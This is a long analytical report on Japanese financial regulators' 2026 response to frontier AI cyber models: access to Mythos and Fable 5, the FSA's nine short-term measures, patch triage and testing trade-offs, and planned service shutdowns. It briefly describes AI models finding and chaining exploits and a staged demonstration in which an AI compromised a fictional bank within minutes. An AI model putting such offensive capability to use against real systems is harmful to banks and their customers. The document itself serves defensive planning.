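Japan's position changed within days of the June announcement. On 10 June, Japanese time, Anthropic released two stronger models, Mythos 5 for security work and Fable 5 for the public. On 12 June, Washington time, the American government issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to switch the models off for every customer to comply. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

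Japan's banks had signed up to use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said that the directive did not affect its other models. Yet Katayama said on 24 June that Mythos was "currently suspended" and that Bessent expected it back shortly. She may have meant Mythos 5, or the banks may have been about to move to it. Or Japan may have lost Mythos Preview as well, despite Anthropic's statement.

PC Watch's *Claude Mythos 5が米一部企業で利用可能に。Fable 5の一般再開はまだ* (2026) reported on 27 June that the US government had first let a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. The government revoked the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digitec's *US government re-authorises Anthropic’s AI models* noted that Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected partners.

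| Who in Japan | Model or tool | What officials or companies have announced |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed major financial institutions | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Access granted by 29 May |
| Japanese government | Mythos Preview | Access granted by 2 June |
| Unnamed financial institutions, almost certainly the megabanks | Mythos Preview | Access granted by 2 June; "Mythos" suspended as of 24 June |
| Hitachi | Mythos Preview | Agreement to join Glasswing, 8 June |
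| The three megabanks | Google's CodeMender, which finds vulnerabilities and writes patches | Available from 24 June |
| General public | Fable 5 | Released 10 June, withdrawn 13 June, restored from 1 July (Japanese time) |

None of these announcements gave access to regional banks, shinkin banks, insurers or brokers. Katayama said on 2 June that Glasswing did not cover all financial institutions. Google's offer was less exclusive because the company planned to put CodeMender on general sale at the end of July, about five weeks after the megabanks could first get it.

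In August Amari wrote that the government and major financial institutions had secured access to Mythos, but that OpenAI had only promised future access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Katayama had said in May that this access had already been granted. Public statements do not make clear which version of Mythos the banks were using by the end of the year.

### An ally's help and its price

Katayama has made the fullest case for seeking access through Washington. In Paris she told the G7 that like-minded countries should all have access to frontier models so that they could reduce vulnerabilities together. In remarks on 3 June, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Anthropic And Cybersecurity* (2026), she said that Japanese banks must not fall behind foreign rivals in security and that the expertise they gained would benefit the whole country.

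The argument depends heavily on timing. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and Katayama thought China might catch up in about the same time. If so, a bank that began searching its code in June had some months to fix what it found before attackers got similar tools. A Japanese model would probably have come too late. Eurozone finance ministers had complained in May, when no EU government had access, which suggests they also valued the head start.

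The case for Japanese independence in AI predates Mythos. In December 2025 the Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, proposed that Japan secure its autonomy by developing AI at home. Katayama's reply, in the FSA's translation, dealt with uses that need Japanese knowledge, such as lending to small regional businesses. The newspaper's proposal was not about cyber defence, but the June directive gave its argument a concrete example. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from an American law firm, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises customers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. The Japanese Bankers Association's warning about keeping access to AI services also supports the case for independence.

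Katayama played down the suspension on 16 June, saying that a pause was "not necessarily a major issue" (FSA translation) because Japan was still setting up its testing environment. She was more worried that the three-day public release had increased the danger. If Washington controlled what information came out, she wanted Japan to have it "on a most-favored basis". That would give Japan higher priority but leave the decisions with the Americans, who restored Mythos 5 to their own organisations first.

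Her other answer was to have several suppliers. She said that with Google's offer, Japan could compare three companies' products. Having several suppliers helps if one company fails, raises its prices or, as in June, is the sole target of an order. It helps much less against a general American restriction, because all three companies are American and OpenAI had also coordinated its offer with Washington.

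In *Fable 5 の提供再開が示す AI 規制の限界* ("The limits of AI regulation shown by Fable 5's return"), 田邉 and 新田 (2026) of the Daiwa Institute of Research argue that Chinese models are catching up fast, so a long suspension would have cost American companies sales. They think this may have helped to bring Fable 5 back, and that governments should write rules on the assumption that such models will spread. If they are right, Washington has reason to avoid long suspensions, and its hold over Japan should weaken with time, though attackers would get the models too.

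American institutions were not guaranteed access either. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC article republished by ChinaTechNews, reported that the Federal Reserve lacked access to Mythos Preview for at least three months after warning the banks about it.

The harm from losing access would depend on how banks use the model. If a bank only searches its own code occasionally, a gap of 18 days, which is how long the June directive lasted, would mostly delay its next search, since flaws it has already patched stay patched. A bank that relied on the model every day to detect intruders or write urgent patches would be much more exposed, and the May request encourages institutions to automate more of this work in the longer term.

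## What the May request tells banks to do about a flood of vulnerabilities

The May request is a two-page letter with a six-page attachment. The FSA and the Bank of Japan addressed it to the representatives of "relevant" businesses, without listing them. It covers financial institutions in general, not only banks. The heads of the FSA's strategy, markets and supervision bureaus, among others, signed the Japanese original.

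The attachment, the Financial Services Agency's *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions in Response to Changes in Threat* (2026), lists the nine measures. They prepare banks for AI finding a great many vulnerabilities in a short time and software makers releasing a flood of patches in response. Because each patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, a bank that cannot keep up with the patches may be in more danger than before.

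A footnote asks institutions to "proceed with their responses" within "approximately one month as a general guideline", a period that would have ended around 22 June. It is unclear whether they were supposed to finish by then or only to be well under way. In the Japanese text, the authorities call the measures stopgaps, to be followed in the longer term by automated handling of vulnerabilities.

The authorities also repeated AISI's April caveat about well-defended systems. They concluded that ordinary good security was still worthwhile and that institutions should keep implementing the FSA's existing guidelines. That conclusion holds even though AISI's December tests have weakened the caveat.

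Six of the measures deal mainly with a bank's own management, patching and defences, and measure 9 deals with information sharing. Of the other two, measure 5 has banks check that their vendors' maintenance contracts cover urgent patching, and measure 8 has them prepare for service stoppages, including proactive suspensions.

### Who decides, and what comes first

Measure 1 puts top executives in charge. They are to treat AI-driven attacks as a company-wide problem and get the business, risk, IT and finance departments to work together. The chief information officer and the chief information security officer help write the plan, track its progress and deal with any problems.

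Executives need to be involved because faster patching means taking engineers off other projects, paying vendors more and sometimes interrupting a service at a bad time, and an IT manager can rarely order any of this alone. The measure fails if executives receive a monthly report but make no decisions. The Financial Services Agency's *Guidelines on Cybersecurity for the Financial Sector* (2024) made much the same point and added that directors may have to pay damages if poor security harms their company or anyone else.

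Under measure 2, the bank lists its most important services and IT systems and concentrates its staff on them. The authorities accept that no bank can greatly enlarge its IT department in a few weeks, so some systems will have to wait. They suggest starting with systems that support critical services and that outsiders can reach over the internet, such as internet banking.

This list is important because five of the other measures apply to the systems on it, but attackers can also target systems left off it. Suppose a bank omits its recruitment website because no customer uses it, but the website runs on the same network as the payment system. An intruder who breaks into the website can then look for a way into the payment system. The bank therefore needs to rank systems by what they connect to as well as by what they do.

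### Clearing technical debt

Measure 3 calls for banks to reduce technical debt on their priority systems before the patches arrive. Technical debt is maintenance that an organisation has put off, which makes later changes harder.

The bank first checks what software each system contains and how the network connects it. If someone announces a flaw in a free component that reads PDF files, a bank with an up-to-date inventory can look up which of its programs contain the component, and in which version. Without an inventory, the bank has to ask every team and vendor, and may spend days finding out whether it is affected. The FSA's 2024 guidelines already told institutions to keep such records, including version numbers and the dates when makers stop supporting a product. They also recommended a "software bill of materials", a machine-readable list of all the components in a program.

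The bank then closes any network ports (the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections) that it does not need. It deletes surplus administrator accounts, since an attacker who gets into one can do almost anything, and installs patches it has missed. It also replaces products that their makers no longer support, because those will not be patched.

These jobs vary widely in size. An engineer can close a port in minutes once the bank is sure that nothing uses it. Replacing an unsupported operating system may mean rewriting and retesting the programs that run on it, which could take a year or more at a bank with decades-old systems. A month is enough time to find the unsupported products and plan for them, but often not enough to remove them.

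### Finding the people

Under Measure 4, banks are to postpone or rearrange projects that affect the priority systems, borrow staff from other IT teams, and confirm that vendors have enough engineers. Banks also need people for triage, which means deciding which vulnerabilities to deal with first.

An example with invented figures shows why. A team that can patch 40 flaws a week keeps up when 30 arrive. If arrivals rise to 100 a week, the backlog grows by 60 a week and reaches 240 after four weeks. If the team patches flaws in the order they arrive, a new one will then wait six weeks. Mythos Preview took about half a day to write exploits for eight Firefox flaws.

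A team twice the size could patch 80 flaws a week, but the backlog would still grow by 20. Borrowed staff would also need time to learn an unfamiliar system, and the people best able to teach them are already doing the patching.

Triage does not shrink the backlog either, but it makes the bank much safer by changing which flaws are in it. If 35 of each week's 100 flaws are dangerous, the original team of 40 can patch all of those on time, so that delays affect only the other 65.

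Nobody knew in May how large the increase would be. In *AI 時代に自社のサイバー対策は正解なのか？* ("Are our cyber measures the right ones for the AI age?"), Sakamoto (坂本, 2026) of the Daiwa Institute of Research estimated it from figures Anthropic published on the day of the request. By his summary, Mythos Preview had examined more than 1,000 open-source projects and found about 23,000 possible vulnerabilities. Anthropic had reported about 1,600 serious ones to the software's maintainers, who had confirmed about 1,450 and were preparing patches for about 100. Sakamoto therefore expected at least 100 important patches, and perhaps 1,500 to 2,000.

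He also expected somebody, probably the Glasswing members, to space out the releases so that companies could keep up, which may have been too hopeful. Kitayama's September article in the business magazine Toyo Keizai, *銀行システム｢停止前夜｣* ("Bank systems on the eve of shutdown") (北山, 2026), reported that the number of published vulnerabilities was rising explosively and that the banks' defence teams faced an "abnormal situation". That number is an imperfect measure of a bank's workload, since many of the vulnerabilities will be in software it does not use.

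Using more AI can also add to the backlog of fixes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how a number of firms were dealing with frontier AI. *What the FCA's frontier AI review means for firms* (Hampshire, 2026) reports that those using AI to look for weaknesses received more suggested fixes than their IT staff could handle.

### Deciding which flaws to patch first

Measure 6 covers how to prioritize vulnerabilities. Banks have usually ranked them by whether an exploit is already in circulation and by their CVSS score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), published by FIRST, an international forum of security teams, rates severity from 0.0 to 10.0. The base score reflects the flaw itself. It is higher if an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, without a password and without tricking anyone into clicking. It is also higher if the attack exposes data, alters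 it or stops the system.

The authorities warn that attackers increasingly use vulnerabilities with low scores and that frontier AI will probably speed this up. They give no figures, but the warning is plausible. Scores rate each flaw separately, so a flaw that does little harm alone may score low even if it is one step in a chain, like those Mythos Preview put together in Linux. The absence of an exploit is also less reassuring than it was, because one may appear almost as soon as the patch does.

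The basic score also leaves out where the software is and what the bank uses it for. In another invented example, a flaw in internet banking scores 5.3 because it lets anyone on the internet see customers' names and account numbers but not change anything. A second flaw scores 9.8 because it gives an attacker complete control of a server, but that server holds archived records, has no internet connection and accepts commands from only two terminals in a locked room.

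The bank might put the chance of an attack in the next month at 30% for the internet-banking flaw and 0.5% for the archive flaw. It might put the damage at ¥300 million for the first, mostly from fraudsters who use the details to pose as the bank, and ¥2 billion for the second. Multiplying chance by damage gives expected losses of ¥90 million and ¥10 million, so the bank should fix the internet-banking flaw first, even though it has the lower score.

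These probabilities are guesses, and a real bank would have to guess too. The result also depends on the archive being as isolated as the network diagram shows. If an engineer once added a connection for remote maintenance and forgot to record it, 0.5% is far too low, so good triage relies on the checks in measure 3. The full CVSS system does let users adjust a score for the availability of exploits and for their own circumstances, but somebody has to do that for every flaw.

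Sakamoto offers a simpler rule for open-source software. He thinks a company has to install a patch within one or two days only if it uses the software in a system that people can reach directly from the internet, and a specialist who has looked at how the company uses it judges that an attack would probably succeed at once and do serious damage. Otherwise the patch may be able to wait for weeks, or may not be needed. He concludes that even if 100 serious patches came out together, a well-prepared company would probably have to rush only a few.

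The rule would save a lot of work, and it is more reassuring than the authorities' own text. Its weak point is the third condition, because a skilled person must spend time on each flaw that passes the first two. The second condition is risky if intruders are already inside the network, because they can reach systems that aren't customer-facing.

### Less testing, more failures

Banks test a patch because the change may break something. They install it on a copy of the system and run ordinary transactions, then harder cases such as month-end interest payments. Measure 6 asks banks to consider "reasonably narrowing the scope of testing", for example by checking only the functions that the patch affects. It asks them to weigh the risk of a failure caused by a bad patch against the risk of an attack on an unpatched system.

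In measure 8, the authorities say top executives should recognise that shorter tests may make system failures more frequent. It is striking that a bank supervisor put this in writing, since customers who cannot reach their money care little whether a criminal attack or a faulty update caused the failure.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that thorough testing takes ten days and lets through one harmful patch in every 1,000 installed, while short testing takes two days and lets through one in every 200. A bank that installs 2,000 patches a year would have ten failures a year with short testing instead of two, but each flaw would stay open for eight fewer days. Whether short testing is better depends on how likely an attack is in those eight days and how much worse it would be than a failed update, which the bank can usually reverse. Short testing is probably better for the internet-banking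 flaw above, but the bank may as well test the archive's patch thoroughly.

Shorter tests do less for the backlog. If testing takes up half the work on each patch, halving the testing would raise the team's output from 40 patches a week to about 53, while 100 arrive each week. Shorter tests mainly help by getting the most urgent patches installed sooner.

The authorities give no formula for the trade-off, and they do not promise leniency if a bank's hurried patch takes down its cash machines. Without such a promise, a cautious executive may well keep testing everything, because a failed update is plainly the bank's own doing and an attack may never come. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in November that some patches for flaws found by AI had caused outages.

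### Protecting what stays unpatched

When a flaw has no patch yet, or a system cannot be patched quickly, measure 7 recommends other defences, starting with the virtual patch. This is a filter in front of the system that detects and blocks attempts to exploit a particular flaw, without changing the software itself. Banks can set up such filters quickly by renting them as a cloud service, known as a web application firewall.

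A virtual patch for the transfer program that wrongly accepts negative amounts would reject any incoming request with a minus sign in front of the amount. The authorities note that the filter checks only traffic that passes through it, so it would not stop the same request sent from a computer inside the bank. They add that it may also miss a variation on the attack, such as a negative number written in another format. Sakamoto says a filter can block many legitimate customers along with the attackers, and thinks its value varies from case to case.

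The authorities also recommend measures against bots, the automated programs that attackers use to try thousands of requests. The rest of measure 7 assumes that someone will get in, and tries to stop them from moving from one machine to the next:

- Network segmentation divides the bank's network into parts with guarded crossings between them, so that an intruder on a branch computer cannot simply connect to the payment system.
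- Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a separate device. The authorities want it for administrator accounts, so that a stolen password is not enough.
- Endpoint detection and response is software on each computer that watches how programs behave, raises an alarm when something looks wrong, and can cut the machine off from the network.

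Each of these defences has gaps. Segmenting an old network is slow because programs may rely on undocumented connections. An exploit that bypasses the login page also bypasses multi-factor authentication. Detection software raises alarms, but staff must be available at all hours to act on them. In AISI's December tests, OpenAI's newest models got past automated defences on a network with no security team, which suggests that banks should pay for security staff as well as the software.

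The authorities say these defences reduce the risk without removing it. A bank that leaves a flaw unpatched is supposed to assess the remaining risk and formally accept it. The 2024 guidelines already required a written assessment and approval from senior management or its equivalent for such exceptions. That was workable for a handful, but with hundreds in a backlog, managers could easily end up approving exceptions without properly reviewing them.

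### Sharing what each bank learns

Measure 9 has banks collect news about frontier AI from Financials ISAC Japan, their industry associations and the authorities, because there is too much for any one bank to follow. It also encourages banks to tell each other what they are doing. For example, if one bank has worked out how to test a common patch in two days instead of ten, others can use its method.

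Every bank benefits when others share information, but sharing takes staff time and may reveal a weakness to competitors. The authorities ask only for "practices", which are easier to share than details of a bank's own flaws but less useful in an emergency. The megabanks may have the most to teach, since they almost certainly have access to Mythos, but Glasswing's terms restrict what members may disclose.

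### The British statement

A week before the May request, the FCA, the Bank of England and the British Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. It covers mostly the same topics in about a page: informed boards, faster handling of vulnerabilities, suppliers, protection and recovery. The two texts differ mainly in how specific they are.

| Subject | May request | British statement of 15 May |
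|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | About one month, as a guideline | None given |
| What AI can do | Not shown to beat well-defended systems | Already exceeds a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost |
| Speed of patching | Rank flaws by risk to the bank's own services; consider less testing | Fix flaws faster and at scale while limiting the operational risks |
| Automation | An aim for the medium to long term | Use where appropriate; consider AI-enabled defences |
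| Insurance | Not mentioned | Consider whether cover is appropriate |
| Deliberate shutdown | Set criteria and procedures in advance | Not mentioned |

The British authorities took a more alarming view of the models than the Japanese did, but made fewer requests that could be checked. It is easier for a bank to show that it has closed its unused ports than that its board has "sufficient understanding". The British went further on AI-enabled defences. The Japanese authorities may have thought that a month was too short to introduce new tools safely, but banks that wait for the longer term will have to respond to automated attacks manually in the meantime.

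The British authorities said in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie agrees in a client note, *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), that there are no new requirements, but sees a clear signal of how the FCA will apply the existing ones. The May request probably works similarly.

For practical detail, the British authorities referred firms to the National Cyber Security Centre's advice on preparing for a "patch wave", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI*. FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) reports that the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, through which the authorities work with the industry, published its own guidance in June. Japanese institutions got their list of tasks in one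 document and about two weeks sooner, which helps small firms that have nobody to piece the advice together.

### Whether the measures are new, sufficient and feasible

Most of the request's content is old. In its 2024 guidelines, the FSA already asked for patching deadlines, inventories, the closing of unneeded ports, tight control of administrator accounts and several layers of defence, and it encouraged institutions to use Financials ISAC Japan. In the subtitle of a May column, Sakamoto wrote that companies needed a change of mindset and more speed, but that the essential measures were the same as before. But in July he described the request as well organised and considered some parts bold: more staff and money across departments, vendor contracts that cover nights and holidays, and criteria for shutting systems down. The request's acceptance of less testing is also bold.

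Repeated advice can still be good. If a bank has not closed its unused ports since 2024, Mythos makes that job more urgent but doesn't change it. But the repetition suggests that something other than a lack of instructions has kept banks from acting.

Kashiwamura argues that the nine measures work only as a set. A bank is still exposed if it patches quickly but has no recovery plan, or has a plan but doesn't know which systems matter. One of the two things he would add is realistic practice attacks, in which specialists imitate a known criminal group's methods against the bank. The 2024 guidelines recommend these attacks, but the nine measures don't include them. He considers them necessary but insufficient, because they rehearse known methods and an AI may combine flaws in ways nobody has thought to rehearse.

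His other addition is that defenders should use AI to search logs, spot intruders and rank patches, with people checking its work. If attackers use AI to search for flaws in hours, he argues, a bank that reads its logs by hand will fall behind however well it is organised. This seems right for the backlog example, where no plausible number of extra staff would close the gap. Using AI for defence also creates a new dependence on AI suppliers, and in July Sakamoto believed that very few companies had begun to use such tools.

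Sakamoto is more pessimistic about the whole approach. He sees no decisive remedy, only steady work that is expensive and slow to take effect, and he expects the danger to return with each new model.

The one-month guideline looks unrealistic for much of this. Within a month, a bank could appoint a responsible executive, choose its priority systems, close ports and rent a web filter, but it could hardly replace unsupported products or divide up an old network. Seven weeks after the request, Sakamoto wrote that his client companies had set up company-wide projects, started mapping their systems and begun looking for patches they had missed, but were otherwise waiting for the flood of vulnerabilities to arrive. He was writing about companies in general, and banks may have been further along.

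The European Central Bank, which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, allowed far more time. It asked banks only for a plan and gave them four months, until 31 October, to submit it, according to Computer Weekly's *European Central Bank demands AI security 'action plan'*. Money is another constraint. In a July article for Toyo Keizai, Takaoka (髙岡, 2026) reported estimates that the countermeasures could cost Japan's banks several hundred billion yen.

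The FSA seems to have treated the month as time to get started. On 9 October, after a series of break-ins exposed customers' identity documents, it told institutions that it was still important to act on the May request.

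## When a bank should shut down its own services

Measure 8 of the May request covers what a bank should do if patching and its other defences fail. The authorities ask top executives to plan for attacks that knock out their systems, and to consider stopping a service themselves before an attack does. This is called a proactive suspension, and it can happen before or during an attack.

A flaw in a bank's internet banking might let an outsider make transfers from any account and take two days to patch. Leaving the service running could let thieves empty accounts. Closing it for a weekend would keep attackers out, but customers could not pay bills online. A bank can sometimes block attacks on a single flaw with a filter, but when serious flaws are found faster than it can patch them, it may always have at least one open to attack.

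Closing the website inconveniences customers, but it stops only attackers who come in that way. An intruder already inside can still move towards the core system, which records customers' balances. To stop that, the bank might have to shut down the core system too. That would nearly close the bank, because cash machines, branches and transfers depend on it.

### From the draft to the bankers' warning

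The idea became public on 20 May, when Jiji Press reported that the working group was considering it. The group was assuming an attack in which Mythos finds far more flaws than the target can patch.

Jiji had written of shutting down "financial systems", but measure 8 of the final text, released two days later, covers only the priority services and systems that each bank lists under measure 2. A bank uses the same list to decide what to patch first, so these are the services customers would miss most. The authorities also broadened the measure by dropping the condition about the number of flaws. In the English version, the FSA asks banks to set criteria for suspension "in the event of heightened cyber risk", which could also mean a single very dangerous flaw or a credible warning.

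The Japanese original describes cases in which a bank has no choice but to stop a system, while the English translation describes suspension as "a contingency option". Someone who read only the English might miss that the authorities see it as a last resort.

On 18 June, four weeks after the letter, Kato, the bankers' association chairman and president of Mizuho Bank, publicly warned that banks might suspend services. According to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026), he feared more sophisticated attacks than banks had anticipated and said that services such as cash machines "could be proactively suspended in order to protect customers' assets". Reuters also listed online banking among the services at risk.

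### What a bank has to prepare

Under Measure 8, banks should check their business continuity plans, emergency contacts and procedures for dealing with customers. They should also write down when and how they would suspend a service, but the authorities supply no model criteria.

A bank might decide in advance, for example, to close internet banking if an outsider can use the flaw to move money, the software's maker or Financials ISAC Japan has confirmed that an exploit works, and no filter reliably blocks it. With such a rule, executives don't have to debate principles during an emergency. The rule also makes it harder for them to put off an unpopular decision by asking for another report.

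A bank may have very little time to decide whether to shut down its services. *「ミュトス」など最先端AIの脅威が迫る* ("The threat from Mythos and other cutting-edge AI draws near", 2026), by the broadcaster TBS, showed a simulated attack on a fictional bank, run with the security firm GMO Flatt Security. The operator's only instruction to the AI was to halt the bank's business. The AI started from a branch computer, found a machine that connected to head office, and locked a head-office computer within minutes. A staged demonstration is weak evidence about real banks, but if attacks can move that fast, a bank has to give someone on duty the authority to shut down services before the executives meet.

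In July the FSA published *金融分野におけるITレジリエンスに関する分析レポート* ("Analysis report on IT resilience in the financial sector", 2026), which treats cutting off a network and reconnecting it as management decisions. Executives have to consider the law, customers, business continuity and the bank's reputation as well as the technical problem, so the FSA wants them to rehearse with other departments and not leave exercises to IT staff. It also commends institutions that are automating more of the work of isolating and stopping infected systems. Automation makes sense for a single infected computer, but few banks would want software to shut down internet banking without human approval.

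The procedure must also deal with transactions already under way. If the bank shuts the system down mid-transfer, the money may leave one account without reaching the other. It is safer to refuse new logins, let current transfers finish, and then close the service. If customers have scheduled wages or rent for the next morning, the bank needs another way to send those payments. It will also need more staff at branches and on the phones.

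Customers need to know which service has stopped, whether their money is safe, how else they can pay and when they will hear more. The bank can draft most of this beforehand. One shinkin bank published *不正アクセス検知時の緊急停止について* ("Emergency suspension when we detect unauthorised access"), a notice that it would halt the use of internet banking if it detected suspicious access. If the halt came at night or over a weekend, it would contact customers on the next business day. That delay may be acceptable when only a few accounts are affected, but if a large bank closed the whole service on a Friday night and said nothing until Monday, rumours would spread.

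Restarting a service can be as hard as stopping it. The FSA describes a case from the year to March 2026 in which a core banking system developed a fault, and switching to the standby system and restarting took so long that it affected later processing too. At another institution, a department worked on the disaster-recovery system without the required management approval and disrupted some cash machines. The FSA also found emergency plans that covered only the first response, not recovery. A suspension may last four days instead of two if the bank has never practised restarting.

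### A break with the rule of never stopping

According to TBS, Japanese banks have an iron rule that they must never stop their systems. The FSA did much to enforce that rule, most famously at Mizuho.

On Sunday 28 February 2021, more than 4,000 of Mizuho Bank's cash machines stopped working, and many swallowed customers' cards and passbooks. Some customers waited beside the machines for hours. More failures followed that year. In September the FSA ordered the bank and its parent company to review their planned system work. In November it ordered them to improve their management, blaming executives for neglecting system risks and expertise and for being insensitive to the effect on customers. The heads of both companies resigned.

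The two best-known advocates of deliberate shutdowns, Kato and Terai, both come from Mizuho, which supervisors punished for those outages. Kato became president of Mizuho Bank after his predecessor resigned over them. Terai, a Mizuho executive, chairs the working group.

The FSA, as supervisor, still gets involved when an institution has an outage. Institutions reported about 1,600 system failures to it in the year to March 2026. They have to explain what caused each failure and how they will prevent another, and the FSA checks how they treated customers where necessary.

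In his July article for Toyo Keizai, Takaoka quoted an executive at a regional bank in Hokuriku, on the Sea of Japan coast, who complained that the authorities had always said "never stop" and were suddenly saying "you may stop". The article's headline describes this as a change in FSA policy to accept shutdowns.

The headline goes further than the request, in which the authorities tell executives to consider suspension in advance but do not say that a bank will escape blame for suspending a service. Measure 8 does not strictly contradict the Mizuho orders, because the FSA punished Mizuho for managing its systems badly, and a planned suspension with an alternative for customers could be good management. But an executive who remembers 2021 will want to know how the FSA would judge a shutdown that proved unnecessary, which the request does not cover.

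The FSA's casebook of past incidents includes an earlier deliberate shutdown, by a cryptocurrency exchange. An intruder had taken over the exchange's official social media account and posted a link to a fake login page. The exchange's own systems were working normally, but it temporarily stopped all its services to protect customers. What was new in May was that the supervisor asked the heads of ordinary banks to consider shutting down their most important services.

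### Weighing an outage against an attack

A simple calculation shows when suspension is worth it. All the figures here are invented. Suppose that closing internet banking until the patch is ready costs a bank ¥2 billion, and that a successful attack would cost ¥100 billion. If *p* is the chance of a successful attack before the patch, staying open has an expected cost of *p* × ¥100 billion. Suspending costs ¥2 billion for certain, so it is cheaper when

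*p* > 2 ÷ 100 = 2%.

The bank should keep the service running at a 1% chance, when staying open costs ¥1 billion on average, but close it at 5%, when the average cost rises to ¥5 billion.

The threshold is low because an attack costs so much more than an outage. A bank that suspends services whenever the chance of an attack is just over 2% will do so about 50 times for every attack it avoids. In the other 49 cases nothing would have happened, so customers will think the bank keeps closing for no reason, and an executive who follows the rule correctly could look incompetent.

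The calculation also doesn't show that suspension is the best choice, because the bank has options besides staying open as it is and closing. If the chance is 3%, staying open costs ¥3 billion on average. A filter that costs ¥100 million and cuts the chance to 1% brings the total to ¥1.1 billion, less than the ¥2 billion for suspension. The bank should then use the filter and stay open. This fits the Japanese text, in which suspension comes after the alternatives have run out.

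If the chance of an attack is the same every day, the length of the wait for a patch makes little difference to the decision. Suppose the ¥2 billion is the cost of a two-day outage, at ¥1 billion a day. If the patch takes ten days, the outage costs ¥10 billion and the threshold rises to 10%, but attackers also have five times as long. These effects roughly cancel out, so the bank only needs to know whether the daily chance is above 1%. In practice, the tenth day probably costs far more than the first, because customers can put off a payment over a weekend but can't put off their rent for long.

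A suspension also reduces the danger only if it blocks the route attackers would use. If half the likely attacks would come through another system, closing internet banking prevents only half the expected loss, and the threshold doubles to 4%.

### What the figures leave out

Loss of confidence could change the threshold a great deal, and a bank needs to include it in the cost of both a suspension and an attack. If a suspension frightens customers into moving their savings elsewhere and this costs the bank another ¥8 billion, the total cost of suspension rises to ¥10 billion and the threshold rises from 2% to 10%. But a successful attack would frighten customers too, probably more. If that doubled the cost of an attack to ¥200 billion, the threshold would fall to 5%.

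The bank's own costs also leave out most of the harm to other people. If a shutdown stops a company from paying wages, its staff may miss their rent and their landlords may miss a loan payment. None of this appears in the bank's accounts. Katayama's April warning about how far trouble spreads in finance also applies to a shutdown the bank chooses, since payments fail to arrive whether an attacker or the bank stops them.

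A shutdown matters most if several banks suspend services together. A customer of one affected bank may have an account at another, but a flaw in widely used software could lead many banks to stop on the same day. The authorities ask each institution to set its own criteria, and measure 8 contains no plan for coordinating them. Even a minor fault can affect many institutions. A glitch in November interrupted cash machines at 128 of them, according to *(Update) Glitch Briefly Disrupts ATMs at 128 Shinkin Banks in Japan* (2026).

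The biggest weakness is the probability, because banks have no long record of AI-driven attacks from which to estimate it. In the article that carried Kato's warning, Reuters also reported that some security specialists thought the alarm was overblown and that a model like Mythos would not immediately let criminals do things they couldn't do before. AISI's December tests suggest otherwise, though they used a simulated network. If one adviser puts the chance at 1% and another at 4%, the bank should stay open on the first estimate and close on the second, and it has no good way to choose between them.

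The calculation is still useful because it shows executives what they disagree about. If all their estimates are well below the threshold, or all are well above it, they can decide without agreeing on a number.

### Panic, harm and provoked shutdowns

A customer who finds a cash machine out of service cannot tell whether the bank shut it down as a precaution or is collapsing. If enough people assume the worst and withdraw their money elsewhere, a suspension meant to protect the bank could start a run on it. Clear notices help, and so does telling people beforehand that a shutdown may come, as Kato did. Neither measure has been properly tested at a large Japanese bank. A bank that does not yet know whether intruders got in also cannot honestly promise that everything is safe.

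Even without panic, a suspension can badly hurt a household with no cash at home or a small firm with wages due that day. Terai responded to this concern in August, telling TBS that protecting customers' data and money means stopping once, making the system safe and then resuming the service. His argument is convincing if thieves would otherwise empty the accounts, but less so when an attack is only a possibility, because customers who cannot pay today are certain to lose out. The case for suspension is much stronger if the bank closes one service and leaves other ways to pay.

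Attackers might also provoke a shutdown. If they know that a bank will close internet banking when it believes a working exploit exists, those who want disruption rather than money may only need to fake the signs of an intrusion. In the invented example, each successful bluff would cost the bank ¥2 billion.

Some evidence suggests that attackers already think about how defenders respond. In June, Trend Micro surveyed 46 security chiefs at financial institutions for *Modern Bank Heists 2026* (2026), and 67% said that attackers had tried to obstruct their response to an incident. The sample is small, Trend Micro sells security products, and obstructing a response differs from tricking a bank into closing.

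The May request does not discuss bluffs. A bank can partly protect itself by keeping its shutdown criteria secret and by requiring confirmation from the software's maker or another bank. But confirmation takes time, and the bank may not have much. A rule strict enough to defeat every bluff would probably be too slow for a real attack.

### Whether any bank has done it

The headline of Kitayama's article of 25 September quotes a warning from front-line bank staff that proactive suspension could come at any time. The article describes a large bank that expanded its cyber defence team from about 300 people to about 500 over the summer. About 50 were its own employees, whom it had transferred or given second roles, and many of the others came from vendors and consultancies. Staff said they were still short of people and had more patches to install that summer than in a normal year.

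The remark reflects strain rather than a measured forecast, though it comes from people who see the unpatched flaws. Three days later Kitayama published an interview with Terai, *顧客を守るために｢銀行システム｣を止める日が来る* ("The day will come when we stop bank systems to protect customers", 2026). In it, Terai described temporarily halting systems as the last means of protecting customers.

As of early December, no Japanese institution is publicly known to have suspended a service because it had more serious flaws than it could patch. The closest case involves eight financial institutions that use an online loan-application system from NTT Data, a member of the working group. Hayashi (林, 2026), in *NTTデータ漏えいで8金融機関がローン申し込みシステム停止* ("Eight financial institutions halt loan application systems after NTT Data leak"), reported on 4 December that all eight had stopped taking applications through the system. Intruders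 had already obtained the names, addresses and other details of 10,638 people who had used Bank of Kyoto's loan site. NTT Data said it would decide when to resume after fully confirming that the system was safe.

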